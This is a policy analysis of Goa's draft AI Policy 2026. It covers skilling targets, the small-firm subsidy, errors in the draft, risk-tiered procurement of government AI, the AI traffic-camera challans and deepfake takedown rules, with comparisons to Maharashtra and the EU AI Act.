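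Patnaik (2026) reports in *State launches ‘Data Daan’ drive to refine Konkani AI model* that the state has also started a pilot campaign called Data Daan ("data donation"). It asks Konkani speakers, language experts and cultural organisations to contribute and check material for the Konkani model on the Bhashini app. The campaign is meant to refine the model, which suggests that some version exists, but there are no known test results. Goans write Konkani in both the Devanagari and Roman alphabets, so a fair test would include both. A model trained mainly on official documents, which use Devanagari, could do badly on text messages written in Roman script.

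Goa's target of 50,000 certified professionals by 2030 amounts to roughly 3% of its residents. Relative to population, it is about 20 times Maharashtra's target of 200,000. Even if "by 2030" means the end of that year, Goa has to certify about 1,000 people a month from the launch.

The draft doesn't define "AI-certified". It separately requires all government officers to take YUVA AI for All, a national online course that lasts under five hours. Goa's government employs tens of thousands of people, so the state could meet much of its target by counting those certificates, without training anyone to build an AI system. The draft also has smaller, more demanding programmes, such as ten PhD fellowships a year and annual support for 50 undergraduates and 50 postgraduates.

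The draft proposes three Centres of Excellence, one for the coast and environment, one for healthcare and life sciences, and one for tourism, heritage and hospitality. Each would get Rs 10 crore over five years. To keep its state funding, a centre would need companies or government bodies to deploy at least three of its solutions each year. An annual public report would list research that is still unpublished or unused after two years.

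This rule is better than any known for Maharashtra's six centres, which have no published measures of success. But the budget is small. A centre with Rs 2 crore a year has about Rs 67 lakh for each of the three required solutions. If it spends half its budget on engineers at Rs 25 lakh each, it can hire four to produce all three.

The quota would also favour products that can be deployed quickly. A hotel-booking chatbot can be in service within months, while researchers may need measurements from several monsoons to test a model of coastal erosion. The draft doesn't define deployment or specify how long a solution must stay in use, so a centre could meet its quota with three chatbots that nobody uses the following year. The state could instead count only tools still in use after 12 months, and give the coastal centre a target over several years.

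The centres are due by 2028. If they open early that year, only about Rs 6 crore of their combined Rs 30 crore will fall within the three-year budget, and later governments will have to fund the rest.

### The subsidy for small firms

Under Udyam AI, the draft's programme for MSMEs, a firm first attends a free workshop to identify problems that AI could solve, then submits a plan with defined outcomes. If officials approve the plan, they release 25% of the capital cost, up to Rs 10 lakh. The firm reports after six and 12 months on whether it has deployed the system. If it hasn't and has no good reason, the state can recover a proportionate part of the money.

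Suppose the owner of a hotel in the beach town of Calangute wants a chatbot. In the workshop, she works out that she loses far more money on food the kitchen throws away than on the problem a chatbot would address. She submits a plan to cut waste by 15% with forecasting software that costs Rs 12 lakh, and the state pays Rs 3 lakh. If she buys the software but never connects it to the kitchen's orders, the state can ask for money back.

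The cap takes effect when spending passes Rs 40 lakh, because 25% of Rs 40 lakh is Rs 10 lakh. Maharashtra reportedly covers up to 20% of the cost, with no known cap per firm.

| Firm's spending | Goa's draft | Maharashtra, at the full 20% and with no ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Rs 12 lakh | Rs 3 lakh | Rs 2.4 lakh |
| Rs 40 lakh | Rs 10 lakh | Rs 8 lakh |
| Rs 50 lakh | Rs 10 lakh | Rs 10 lakh |
| Rs 1 crore | Rs 10 lakh | Rs 20 lakh |

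Goa's draft is more generous than Maharashtra's policy for spending below Rs 50 lakh, where most small firms' spending would fall. It would also reach more firms relative to the state's population. Maharashtra plans to support 5,000 firms and Goa 600, but Maharashtra has about 80 times as many people.

If all 600 firms received the maximum, the subsidies would cost Rs 60 crore, or 24% of the reported budget. A year of GPUs and the first year of the three centres would bring the total to about Rs 78 crore, leaving around Rs 170 crore for training, schools, the Konkani model, staff and everything else. The payment to small firms would therefore have been affordable.

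The main advantage of Goa's design is the free diagnosis. A small firm often learns about AI from a salesperson, and a plain percentage subsidy supports whatever it then decides to buy. Maharashtra may add a similar step in its detailed rules, but none of the accounts mentions one. The diagnosis only helps if the person giving it has nothing to sell, and the draft does not specify who will run the workshops. Under the draft, Goa-based suppliers also get preference "wherever possible", which could narrow a firm's choice.

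Recovering the money would be difficult. Officials pay when they approve the plan, before the firm has deployed anything, and recovering Rs 3 lakh from a hotel that has closed may cost more than it brings in. The state could hold back half the subsidy until the six-month report. That would be harder on firms short of cash, but they already have to find the other 75% of the cost.

The two reports also cover only whether the system is in use. The hotel owner keeps the money if she runs her software every day, even if she throws away as much food as before. The draft requires outcomes in the plan, so asking for them again at 12 months would be easy.

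As in Maharashtra, it is unclear whether monthly software subscriptions qualify for the subsidy. A firm should ask about this, and whether the subsidy still exists, before it signs a contract. If the launched policy offers only assessments and advice, the owner would still learn that her problem is food waste, but she would pay for the software herself.

### Faults in the draft

The April draft schedules Phase 1 for April to December 2026 and Phase 2 for January 2026 to March 2027, so the second phase begins before the first. The Phase 2 start date is almost certainly an error for January 2027, which would leave three months to open test programmes in tourism, health and fisheries, set up a dataset catalogue, and train procurement officers and senior officials. The Phase 1 deadline for a working process to assess high-risk systems was also too early, falling in September 2026, a month before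 the policy's launch.

The draft also gives two dates for a procurement toolkit, a guide for departments to use when they buy AI. The list of government actions gives 2029, while the performance targets and the timeline give 2027. The same list has a checklist due in 2027 as part of the toolkit. The intended date is probably 2027, since the policy would be about to expire by 2029.

An annex comparing state policies describes Goa as the "only state with a dedicated, mandated regional language AI programme". But the same row of the table lists a Telugu model in Telangana, Hindi tools in Rajasthan, Odia projects in Odisha and a Tamil language model in Tamil Nadu. Goa could argue that only its programme is mandated, but the table doesn't show that the others are optional. Elsewhere, the annex makes the narrower and believable claim that Goa is the only state with a mandate for a Konkani model.

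Smaller inconsistencies suggest that several people wrote the draft and nobody read the whole text at the end. The small-firm programme is called Udyam AI in some places and AI Disha in others. The policy lasts three years, but its outside evaluation is scheduled for the fourth. The draft also plans to select a network of 100 "industry experts" from a pool of 500 schoolteachers.

Business Standard's account of the launched policy covers none of these points, so it is unclear whether the government corrected them. The first details to check in the final text are the month Phase 2 begins and the year the toolkit is due. The toolkit's date matters because departments buying AI must do so without it until it is released.

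### Why Goa might choose differently

Goa has little land for large industrial sites and gets most of its electricity from outside the state, so it is a poor place for big data centres. Tourism and hospitality make up about 16% of its output, and the state had over 10.8 million tourist arrivals in 2025, according to the draft, or nearly seven for every resident. Many of the businesses that serve these tourists are small hotels, restaurants, taxi operators and beach shacks. A free diagnosis and a few lakh rupees might help these firms, but a capital subsidy for large investors would not.

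The April draft's sector plans include predicting crowds at beaches, warning lifeguards of rip currents, forecasting fish prices and rating hotels on sustainability. In July, before the final policy launched in October, the tourism department invited bids to develop, finance and run an AI tourism platform, along with two heritage-themed cruise vessels, according to The Navhind Times' *Goa tourism to get AI boost* (2026). Asking the bidder to provide finance saves the state money at the start, but the contract then has to settle who earns from visitors' data.

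The draft's planned tourism assistant shows the risk of using the Konkani model for everything. It would serve visitors in Konkani, Hindi, English, Portuguese, Russian and German, "powered by the Konkani LLM". An ordinary multilingual model would better serve a Russian tourist asking about buses, with the Konkani model kept for Konkani speakers.

Goa also wants to attract technology companies, but its small size makes this harder. One of the draft's targets is for five global AI companies to have a presence in the state by 2028. The draft offers a seven-year refund of state goods and services tax to AI companies that set up research centres with at least 50 Goan employees, but doesn't define who counts as Goan. A team of 50 would be small in Pune, but a company in Goa might have to hire a noticeable share of the state's experienced AI engineers to reach that number.

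Goa's government plans to map residents' skills and match them with what startup founders need, according to Business Standard's *Unicorns on the beach* (2026). It would be better to finish the map before training most of the 50,000 people, since many of them may otherwise have to move to Pune or Bengaluru to use what they have learned. A hotel manager who learns to forecast bookings can use the skill in Goa immediately, and the state has far more jobs like that than jobs building AI models.

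## How a Goa department would classify and buy an AI system

Goa's April draft also contains rules for the state's own use of AI. Unlike Maharashtra's readiness audit, which covers whole departments, these rules apply to individual systems. A department would sort each system into one of four risk tiers, and a system in the highest permitted tier would need an approved risk assessment before going into service.

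This procedure comes from the Government of Goa's *Goa Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy 2026 (Draft)* (2026). It is unclear whether the launched policy kept these rules, because Business Standard's account of it does not mention risk tiers or purchasing. A department should check the procedure against the notified text before relying on it.

### The four tiers

| Tier | Definition | Examples in the draft | What the department must do |
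|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Uses the state will neither buy nor permit in public functions | Social scoring of citizens; untargeted mass collection of biometric data; emotion recognition for routine monitoring at school or work; fake intimate images | Stay away from them |
| High risk | Output materially influences decisions about rights, entitlements, health, safety or legal standing | Hospital triage; student assessment; subsidy scoring; law-enforcement tools | Meet four conditions before use |
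| Medium risk | Improves operations but could affect safety or rights | Tourism crowd management; traffic routing that affects emergency services; checks of building plans | Nothing specific to this tier |
| Low risk | Internal productivity and analytics with no direct effect on citizens | None | Follow data-protection and cybersecurity rules |

Departments and other state entities must classify their AI systems. The policy also applies to systems that are run from outside Goa but have substantial effects there, so a department can't avoid it by using a server in Bengaluru.

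The draft's medium-risk tier is the weak one because it covers systems that could affect someone's safety but attaches no duties to them. Departments also classify their own systems, and no one is assigned to check the result, so an official who wants to deploy a product quickly has an incentive to call it medium risk.

Some ordinary products may unexpectedly count as high risk. The high-risk tier includes generative AI in public services that can produce "synthetic media", and elsewhere the draft counts fabricated text as synthetic media. Read literally, this includes the chatbot Goa plans for its services portal by 2027.

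### What a high-risk system needs

The draft sets four conditions, and a department must meet all of them before the system goes into service:

1. **AI Impact Assessment:** a written account of the risks and of how the department will reduce them, which someone must approve. The draft does not specify who.
2. **Human Oversight Plan:** arrangements for people to supervise the system. A useful plan would name the official who can overrule it.
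3. **Documentation:** papers on the model and its data, filed with the state's IT department.
4. **Security and logging:** controls that meet the "State AI Assurance Standard". The draft has no description of this standard, no publisher for it and no date.

The third condition could cause the most trouble for buyers. Developers of the leading commercial models publish little about their training data, so a supplier that builds on one won't have the details to hand over. The IT department will have to either accept the developer's public summary or exclude many of the strongest products.

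Any AI purchase above Rs 10 lakh also needs a Technical Assessment Memorandum. The draft doesn't specify what the memorandum must contain, and it's unclear whether the limit applies to one year's bill or the whole contract. A department could easily present a subscription at Rs 3 lakh a year as a small purchase, even though it costs Rs 12 lakh over four years. The four conditions apply at any price, so even a free trial of a high-risk system would have to meet them.

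The tender then goes through Info Tech Corporation of Goa, the state's technology purchasing agency. The tender must include clauses on the risk tier, the impact assessment, model documentation, the state's right to audit and incident reporting. Suppliers must disclose where they process data abroad and how much energy the system uses. Generative products must support watermarks.

Once a high-risk system is running, an outside auditor examines it every year, and again after a serious incident. The state would accept audits aligned with ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. That saves suppliers money, but a company could meet the standard and still sell a model that misreads one in five Konkani applications.

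A supplier that breaks the rules can lose its payment, its contract or its right to bid for state work. The draft has no penalty for a department that skips the assessment.

### Software that scores subsidy applications

Suppose the fisheries department wants to spend Rs 18 lakh on software to score applications for a boat-engine subsidy. The software would be high-risk, because the draft lists subsidy scoring as an example of that tier. It would stay in that tier even if an official signed each decision, because the score can materially influence the official.

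The impact assessment should start with the people the software could wrongly refuse. The department could run the software on 400 old applications that experienced staff decided, then compare its errors across villages, boat types, and scripts (Devanagari and Roman).

The draft also bars departments from using AI as the sole basis for any adverse administrative decision, and requires human review and an explanation. The oversight plan therefore needs to give the reviewing officer enough time to review the decision.

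A more limited product is harder to classify because its task may resemble low-risk office work. Software that only checks whether an applicant has attached a boat licence can still affect who gets a subsidy if it sends incomplete forms to the back of the queue and the money runs out before staff reach them. The department should treat it as high risk unless staff handle every form in order of arrival.

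### Crowd prediction on a beach

The draft lists tourism crowd management as medium-risk, so a system that predicts how many people will be on Calangute beach at 5 pm would seem to need no assessment. The draft also calls for crowd prediction to feed real-time safety alerts, and for cameras at busy beaches to detect swimmers in distress, rip currents, unattended luggage and public disorder. It requires a Human Oversight Plan, one of the four high-risk conditions, for all such surveillance, but never moves these systems into the high-risk tier.

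The risk tier should depend on how the prediction is used. A forecast that helps the tourism department plan parking is medium risk. If the same forecast determines how many lifeguards are on duty, it is high risk, because a mistake could lead to a death and the high-risk definition covers decisions about safety. Sending reports of disorder to the police brings the system close to law-enforcement surveillance, which is also high risk.

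A beach camera can count people without identifying them. The contract should forbid the supplier from identifying faces or keeping footage longer than the alert requires, because a camera that builds a face database would move towards the prohibited tier.

### The traffic cameras

The third case is Goa's AI traffic cameras, which the state began using to issue fines at 26 junctions on 1 August 2026, according to The Goan's *Beware! AI-enabled traffic challans go live from today* (2026). A challan is a notice of a traffic offence with a fine, and an e-challan is the electronic version. The cameras check for riding without a helmet, using a phone while driving, speeding, illegal parking and several other offences.

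Goa had tried this before with its current supplier, Beltech AI, a Bengaluru company. *Launch of Intelligent Traffic Management System (ITMS) at Goa* (2024), a government note, records that the chief minister launched the earlier system in March 2023, with Beltech as one of two suppliers of violation data. The system at the Merces junction stopped working soon afterwards, according to The Goan's *AI traffic surveillance hits early technical glitches* (2026).

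On a plain reading, the cameras belong in the high-risk tier, because they are law-enforcement tools and a fine affects a person's legal standing. The draft's annex also provides for a Human Oversight Plan and a complaints process for automated traffic enforcement. But the system can also adjust traffic lights to the length of the queue, and traffic routing is one of the draft's medium-risk examples. The draft doesn't specify whether a department should classify a product as a whole or each function separately. It would be safer to classify the whole product at the highest tier that any of its functions reaches.

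The four conditions apply before a system enters service, but these cameras were issuing fines almost three months before the policy launched. However, the draft aims to have every government AI system classified by December 2027. The minister plans to add 29 camera locations by next year, which would be a natural time to require an assessment.

National law provides the basis for the cameras. The transport minister told the Rajya Sabha (2024), the upper house of Parliament, that a 2019 amendment to the Motor Vehicles Act allows electronic enforcement and that the central government issued detailed rules in August 2021. Those rules also require a yearly certificate of accuracy for each device. Most of what is known about Goa's procedure comes from The Goan's *Smart challans coming; 9 road violations to be auto-detected in Phase-1* (2026).

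| Safeguard | Position |
|---|---|
| Evidence | Photographs or video with every challan, which the motorist can view |
| Notice | Text message within 3 days, paper copy within 15 |
| Challenge | 45 days to pay or contest on the portal |
| Testing | Complete, according to an unnamed source; no published results |
| Check by an officer before the fine | None reported |
| Error rate | Unpublished |
| AI Impact Assessment | None known |

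The most important problem is that no officer appears to review a fine before it is issued. Goemkarponn, a Goan news site, reported in June that the system would generate e-challans "without the need for manual intervention". If so, the system conflicts with the draft's ban on adverse decisions by AI alone. Motorists can contest a fine, but this brings in human review only after the fine is issued, and only for those who notice the message and have time to object.

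The three days before the text message is due would be enough time for a check. At 30 seconds a case, an officer could check 300 cases in two and a half hours. The system recorded 23,255 violations on its first day of operation in July, according to The Goan's *AI traffic surveillance flags 35K violations in 48 hours* (2026), and checking them all would take 194 hours. One officer could check every fine at the lower volume, but the higher one would need a team of about 24.

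During trials, the software produced challans against new vehicles for lacking a pollution certificate, which they don't need for the first year. An owner who renewed slightly late could also be penalised for the previous year. Officials stopped the rollout to fix these errors. According to the unnamed source in The Goan's *Goa gears up for high-tech blitz on traffic violations* (2026), all testing and certification was complete by June.

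Cameras can also misidentify objects. In November the Malayalam newspaper Madhyamam (2026) reported complaints, apparently from Bengaluru, that AI cameras had mistaken a guitar for a person and treated a turban as a missing helmet. A photograph would quickly clear the rider with the guitar, but it wouldn't help the owner of a new car with no pollution certificate, because the mistake there is in the rule or the record. Goa needs to test for both kinds of error.

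Incomplete records are a particular problem for visitors. A separate AI system at Goa's border checkposts wrongly fined vehicles from Karnataka, Maharashtra and Telangana because their pollution certificates were not fully linked to VAHAN, the national vehicle database, according to The Navhind Times' *AI vehicle checking system faces flak over challan errors*. Officials said they were cancelling the wrong fines. The junction cameras also use VAHAN, so visitors from these states could face the same error there unless the data has since been linked.

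Errors can also add up, because the system puts all of a vehicle's violations on one challan and the fine for using a phone while driving rises from Rs 1,000 to Rs 10,000 for a repeat offence. In July 2025 Herald Goa reported that a man had received a challan for Rs 13,000 from an earlier camera system, mostly for violations that turned out to be false. Officials blamed a software update that had not gone through.

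By early September the cameras had detected 10,41,958 (about 1.04 million) violations, but the state had issued only 5,684 e-challans and 81 notices, according to The Navhind Times' *State's AI camera system detects over 10.41 lakh traffic violations* (2026). That is one e-challan for every 183 detections. Many of the detections probably date from the months before fines began, when the cameras were recording up to 52,000 violations a day, so the gap does not show that the other detections were mistakes.

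The government was also deliberately lenient. In August the transport minister, Mauvin Godinho, called the enforcement "a sort of trial" and said daily violations had fallen from thousands to a few hundred, according to The Goan's *AI camera rollout still on 'trial'* (2026). Better driving may explain much of that fall, but engineers were also calibrating the software, which would lower the count even if nobody drove differently. Monthly figures for detections, fines, challenges and cancellations would help separate the two effects.

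The Goan's *No more grace* (2026) reported that Godinho defended the cameras by saying a Supreme Court committee on road safety told Goa to use the technology because of Goa's high accident rate. The fines go to a Road Safety Fund. How the operator earns its money is not reported but should be, because a company that earned a share of each fine would gain from false ones.

The purchasing rules might not have caught any of this. The draft relies on Info Tech Corporation of Goa to put the right clauses in every tender, but the Public Works Department is running the camera project as a public-private partnership. If such projects bypass the corporation, contracts for the state's largest AI systems could lack those clauses.

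### When someone reports a deepfake

A deepfake is a fake or altered video, image or recording that misrepresents a real person or event. The draft adds a support desk for victims to the state's Cyber Cell, a police unit. The desk is due in 2027, and people would reach it through the existing national helpline, 1930, or the national cybercrime website.

Suppose a woman in Margao finds a fake intimate image of herself online and complains at 9 am on Monday. The desk must acknowledge her complaint by 9 am on Tuesday, send the platform a takedown request by 9 am on Wednesday, and update her on the investigation by the following Monday. She can ask for a woman officer, gets access to legal aid, and doesn't have to reveal her identity publicly. The draft also includes plans for a 24-hour route to the platforms for intimate images, election fakes and impersonation of officials, but no explanation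 of how it fits with the 48-hour deadline for takedown requests.

She shouldn't wait for Wednesday, because the national rules give a platform two hours to act on a complaint from the person shown in an intimate or impersonating image. The quickest course is to complain to the platform herself on Monday morning, save the evidence, and then call the Cyber Cell.

Goa can't write its own takedown law for platforms, because the central government makes the rules under the Information Technology Act. The advisories and the rapid-response route in the draft are therefore requests. The state has one stronger tool, a formal notice that content is unlawful, sent by a state official or police officer who is senior enough. A platform that ignores the notice for more than three hours risks losing its legal protection for what users post. An email from the support desk doesn't have that effect, so the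 Cyber Cell needs a senior officer on call.

The draft describes the three-hour limit correctly in outline but wrongly attributes it to an amendment of November 2025. The change that took effect that month restricted which officials can demand removal. An amendment of 10 February 2026, which took effect ten days later, cut the limit from 36 hours to three and introduced the duty to label AI-generated content. The limit applies to platforms of every size, but the draft mentions only the largest.

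The draft also calls the labelling duty the "Significant Grievance Indicator provisions". This is almost certainly a wrong expansion of SGI, which stands for "synthetically generated information" in the rules. Using the phrase in a takedown notice would confuse the platform's lawyers.

A more serious problem with the timetable is that the state directive on synthetic media is due in the second quarter of 2027, just after Goa's next assembly election, which is due by March. The draft cites as a benchmark Kerala's rule for election periods, under which AI-made or manipulated election content needs a label and must come down within three hours.

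### The missing authority and the September deadline

The procedure depends on the Goa AI Authority, which must publish the purchasing framework and the Risk Classification Schedule, the official list that would settle cases like the beach cameras. The draft's chapter on institutions includes an advisory council under the chief minister, a non-profit company, a chief data officer and an AI officer in each department, but not the Authority. The Authority does appear in the budget headings and in a timeline under which the government would create it by executive order before the end of 2026. The draft gives no details of its members, powers or independence.

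The omission has already led to inconsistency about who should keep a list of deepfake-detection tools. One passage assigns the job to the Authority, and two others assign it to the IT department.

The impact-assessment process was due by September 2026. There is no confirmation that it exists, or that the government has created the Authority. The full procedure is probably not ready, because the draft requires 45 to 60 days of public consultation before the risk schedule is final. If the consultation had opened on 22 October, the day of the launch, it could not have ended before 6 December.

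A department that needs to buy an AI system now can still complete most of the process. It can write its own assessment, ask an official from another department to approve it, and send the documents to the IT department. The advisory council, which has the power to issue guidelines, could publish a short interim list of high-risk uses.

Oddly, the purchasing framework is also supposed to monitor compliance with "the GDPR and AI Act", the European Union's data-protection and AI laws. Neither normally applies to a Goan department serving people in Goa, and a supplier in Panaji couldn't easily prove compliance with them because no Indian regulator enforces them.

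The idea behind the clause may be good, because the GDPR restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and India's data-protection law has no equivalent. But if Goa wants that protection, the tender should spell out the duty. A bare reference to European law could lead to a dispute about which duties apply and from when. Most of the AI Act's high-risk duties were originally due in August 2026, but months before Goa published its draft, the European Commission had proposed postponing them.

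National rules may supersede both states' policies. On 8 October the central IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a draft paper on AI regulation within 30 days, according to Business Standard's *Govt to release draft AI regulation paper within 30 days* (2026). Departments should check for the draft before fixing the terms of a long contract, and include a clause that lets them change those terms if the law changes.

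### How the tiers compare with Europe's

Goa's tiers closely resemble those of the AI Act, which people usually describe as having four levels: banned practices, high-risk systems, systems with transparency duties, and everything else. Goa's policy and the Act both ban social scoring, restrict emotion recognition at work and in schools, and treat software that decides on public benefits as high risk.

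The two differ at the third level. In Europe, this level carries a specific duty to tell people that they are dealing with a machine or looking at AI-generated content. Goa applies a similar duty to all government chatbots and leaves its medium tier empty. The AI Act also requires most public bodies to register their high-risk systems in an EU database. Goa's draft provides for a yearly summary of its risk register, which is less useful to someone who wants to know today whether software scored her application.

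Goa's policy is stricter than the EU's AI Act in places. It counts a camera that spots missing helmets as high risk. The Act probably doesn't, because its list of high-risk police tools covers such things as lie detectors and predictions of reoffending. Goa also counts the police's own deepfake detectors as high risk. The European Commission proposed the same in 2021, but the final law left it out.

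The largest difference between the EU's AI Act and Goa's policy is legal force. The Act binds private companies, with fines of up to 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide turnover. Goa's policy, like Maharashtra's, can penalise only companies that want the state's business.

### Whether a small state needs such rules

One reasonable objection is that Goa's government is too small for these rules. Its services portal covers 41 departments, and few of them are likely to have anyone who can judge a model's documentation. The draft would give each department an AI officer, a yearly adoption plan and a readiness assessment, on top of the work for each system. Staff with this much to do may copy another department's assessment instead of doing their own. Startups may also struggle to pay for an outside audit that a large company could afford, so the rules could hurt the local suppliers Goa wants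 to help.

The workload would be modest. If each of Goa's 41 departments has five AI systems, one of them high risk, there would be 205 systems to classify and 41 to assess. At 15 working days each, the assessments would take 615 days, or about three people working for a year. If an outside audit costs Rs 5 lakh, 41 audits would cost Rs 2.05 crore a year, around 2.5% of the policy's average yearly budget. Finding three people who can do the work well may be harder than paying them, but Goa could share them, or whole assessments, with other states that buy the same products.

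Small administrations arguably also need the rules more than large ones. A supplier usually knows far more about its product than the official buying it, and standard clauses make up some of the difference. Residents applying for a subsidy can't go to another government instead. Because one agency handles most of its technology tenders, Goa is also better placed than a large state to enforce the clauses.

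The state's experience with the cameras supports a shorter version of the rules. A trial exposed the pollution-certificate error before fines began, and it delayed the state by a few months. Goa could require a trial, a published error rate and a human check for every high-risk system, and put each system on a public list. It could leave the energy disclosures and most of the annual reports until it has the staff to read them.
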